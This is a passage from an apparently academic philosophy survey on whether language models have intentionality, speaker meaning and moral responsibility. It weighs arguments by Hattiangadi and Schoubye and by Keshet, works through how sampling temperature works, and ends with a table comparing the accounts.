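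Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this kind of intention, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the word has in the sentence. This is true only at the start of the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer adjusts a word's vector in light of the words before it, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. Researchers could change one vector into the other, as they did with the Othello discs, and see whether the model then wrote about the other kind of bat. If it did, an internal state specific to one meaning would help to explain the model's words, much as Sita's thought explains hers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state is about animals, but they would then need a theory of what makes a state about animals, and could no longer rely on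 the claim about vectors.

They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would be exactly like one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But it is hard to see how the statistics could be the same. People often write that cats purr because cats do purr, and they would have no reason to write it if "cats" meant trees. Even if the example is possible, a similar one applies to people. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid that people call "water" is not H₂O, and argued that someone there could be internally just like a person on Earth but mean something different by the word. Most philosophers who accept this conclude that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, not that speakers mean nothing.

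Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models' outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend a competent speaker produced them. They call this apparent meaning "ersatz meaning", which is different from Haugeland's ersatz intentionality. Readers might pretend the same about an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. Grindrod's argument suggests that the two cases differ in an important way, since the trail resembles English words by accident, whereas a model produces those words because people have used them.

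Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and be committed to them. Keshet thinks this requires original intentionality, which he calls "intrinsic". Once a model has calculated its probabilities, the software usually picks the next token at random, which makes the output vary but is not a choice.

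Keshet is right about that, but the randomness is optional. If only two tokens are in contention and their scores differ by d, the probability of the one with the higher score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the picks are. If d is 3, p is about 0.95 at a temperature of 1 and 0.998 at a temperature of 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the temperature falls to zero. Whatever led the model to favour that token is the same at every temperature. To show that a model does not choose, Keshet therefore has to show it from how the scores arise.

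He says that the scores reflect statistical patterns in text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled attempts. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning also gives a system goals. Having goals means that the scores reflect more than patterns in other people's writing, though it is not the same as being committed.

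Keshet also holds that a system needs original intentionality before it can have commitments, whereas Haugeland holds that commitment is part of what makes a system's states about objects. If Haugeland is right, one cannot first establish that a model's states are about nothing and then infer that it has no commitments. One would have to look for the commitments directly.

These accounts set such different conditions that the same system can meet some of them and fail others:

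| Account | What it requires | Do current trained systems meet it? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugeland's conditions | Holding objects to standards, detecting violations and refusing to tolerate them | In part: many detect violations, but evidence of commitment is weak and for several models negative | Repairing violations in many unfamiliar domains, and giving up a domain that cannot work |
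| Niche construction | Taking part in a practice whose members correct each other and answer to things | In part: models learn from records of the practice and accept some corrections | Agents that keep what they learn from corrections and also correct others |
| Concepts without language | Recombining representations systematically and spontaneously | Mostly, though models usually act only when prompted | Widespread failure on new combinations of familiar parts |
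| Tracking functions | States that selection or learning kept because they track something | Yes, although it is often unclear what they track | Finding that the states do not affect what the system does |
| Learned goals | Learning to act for the sake of later results | Yes for agents trained by reinforcement learning, no for models trained only to predict text | Finding that reinforcement learning explains little of an agent's behaviour |
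| Attributed beliefs and desires | Internal representations and stable dispositions to act | Representations yes, stable dispositions uncertain | Goals that stay the same across sessions and changes of wording |
| Speakers' intentions | Thoughts that explain a speaker's words and settle their meaning | Disputed | Showing that changing an internal state from one meaning to another changes what the model goes on to write |
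| Moral responsibility | Original intentionality, and taking one's actions as one's own | Not shown | A system that stands by its decisions, or takes them back, for reasons it can give and acts on |
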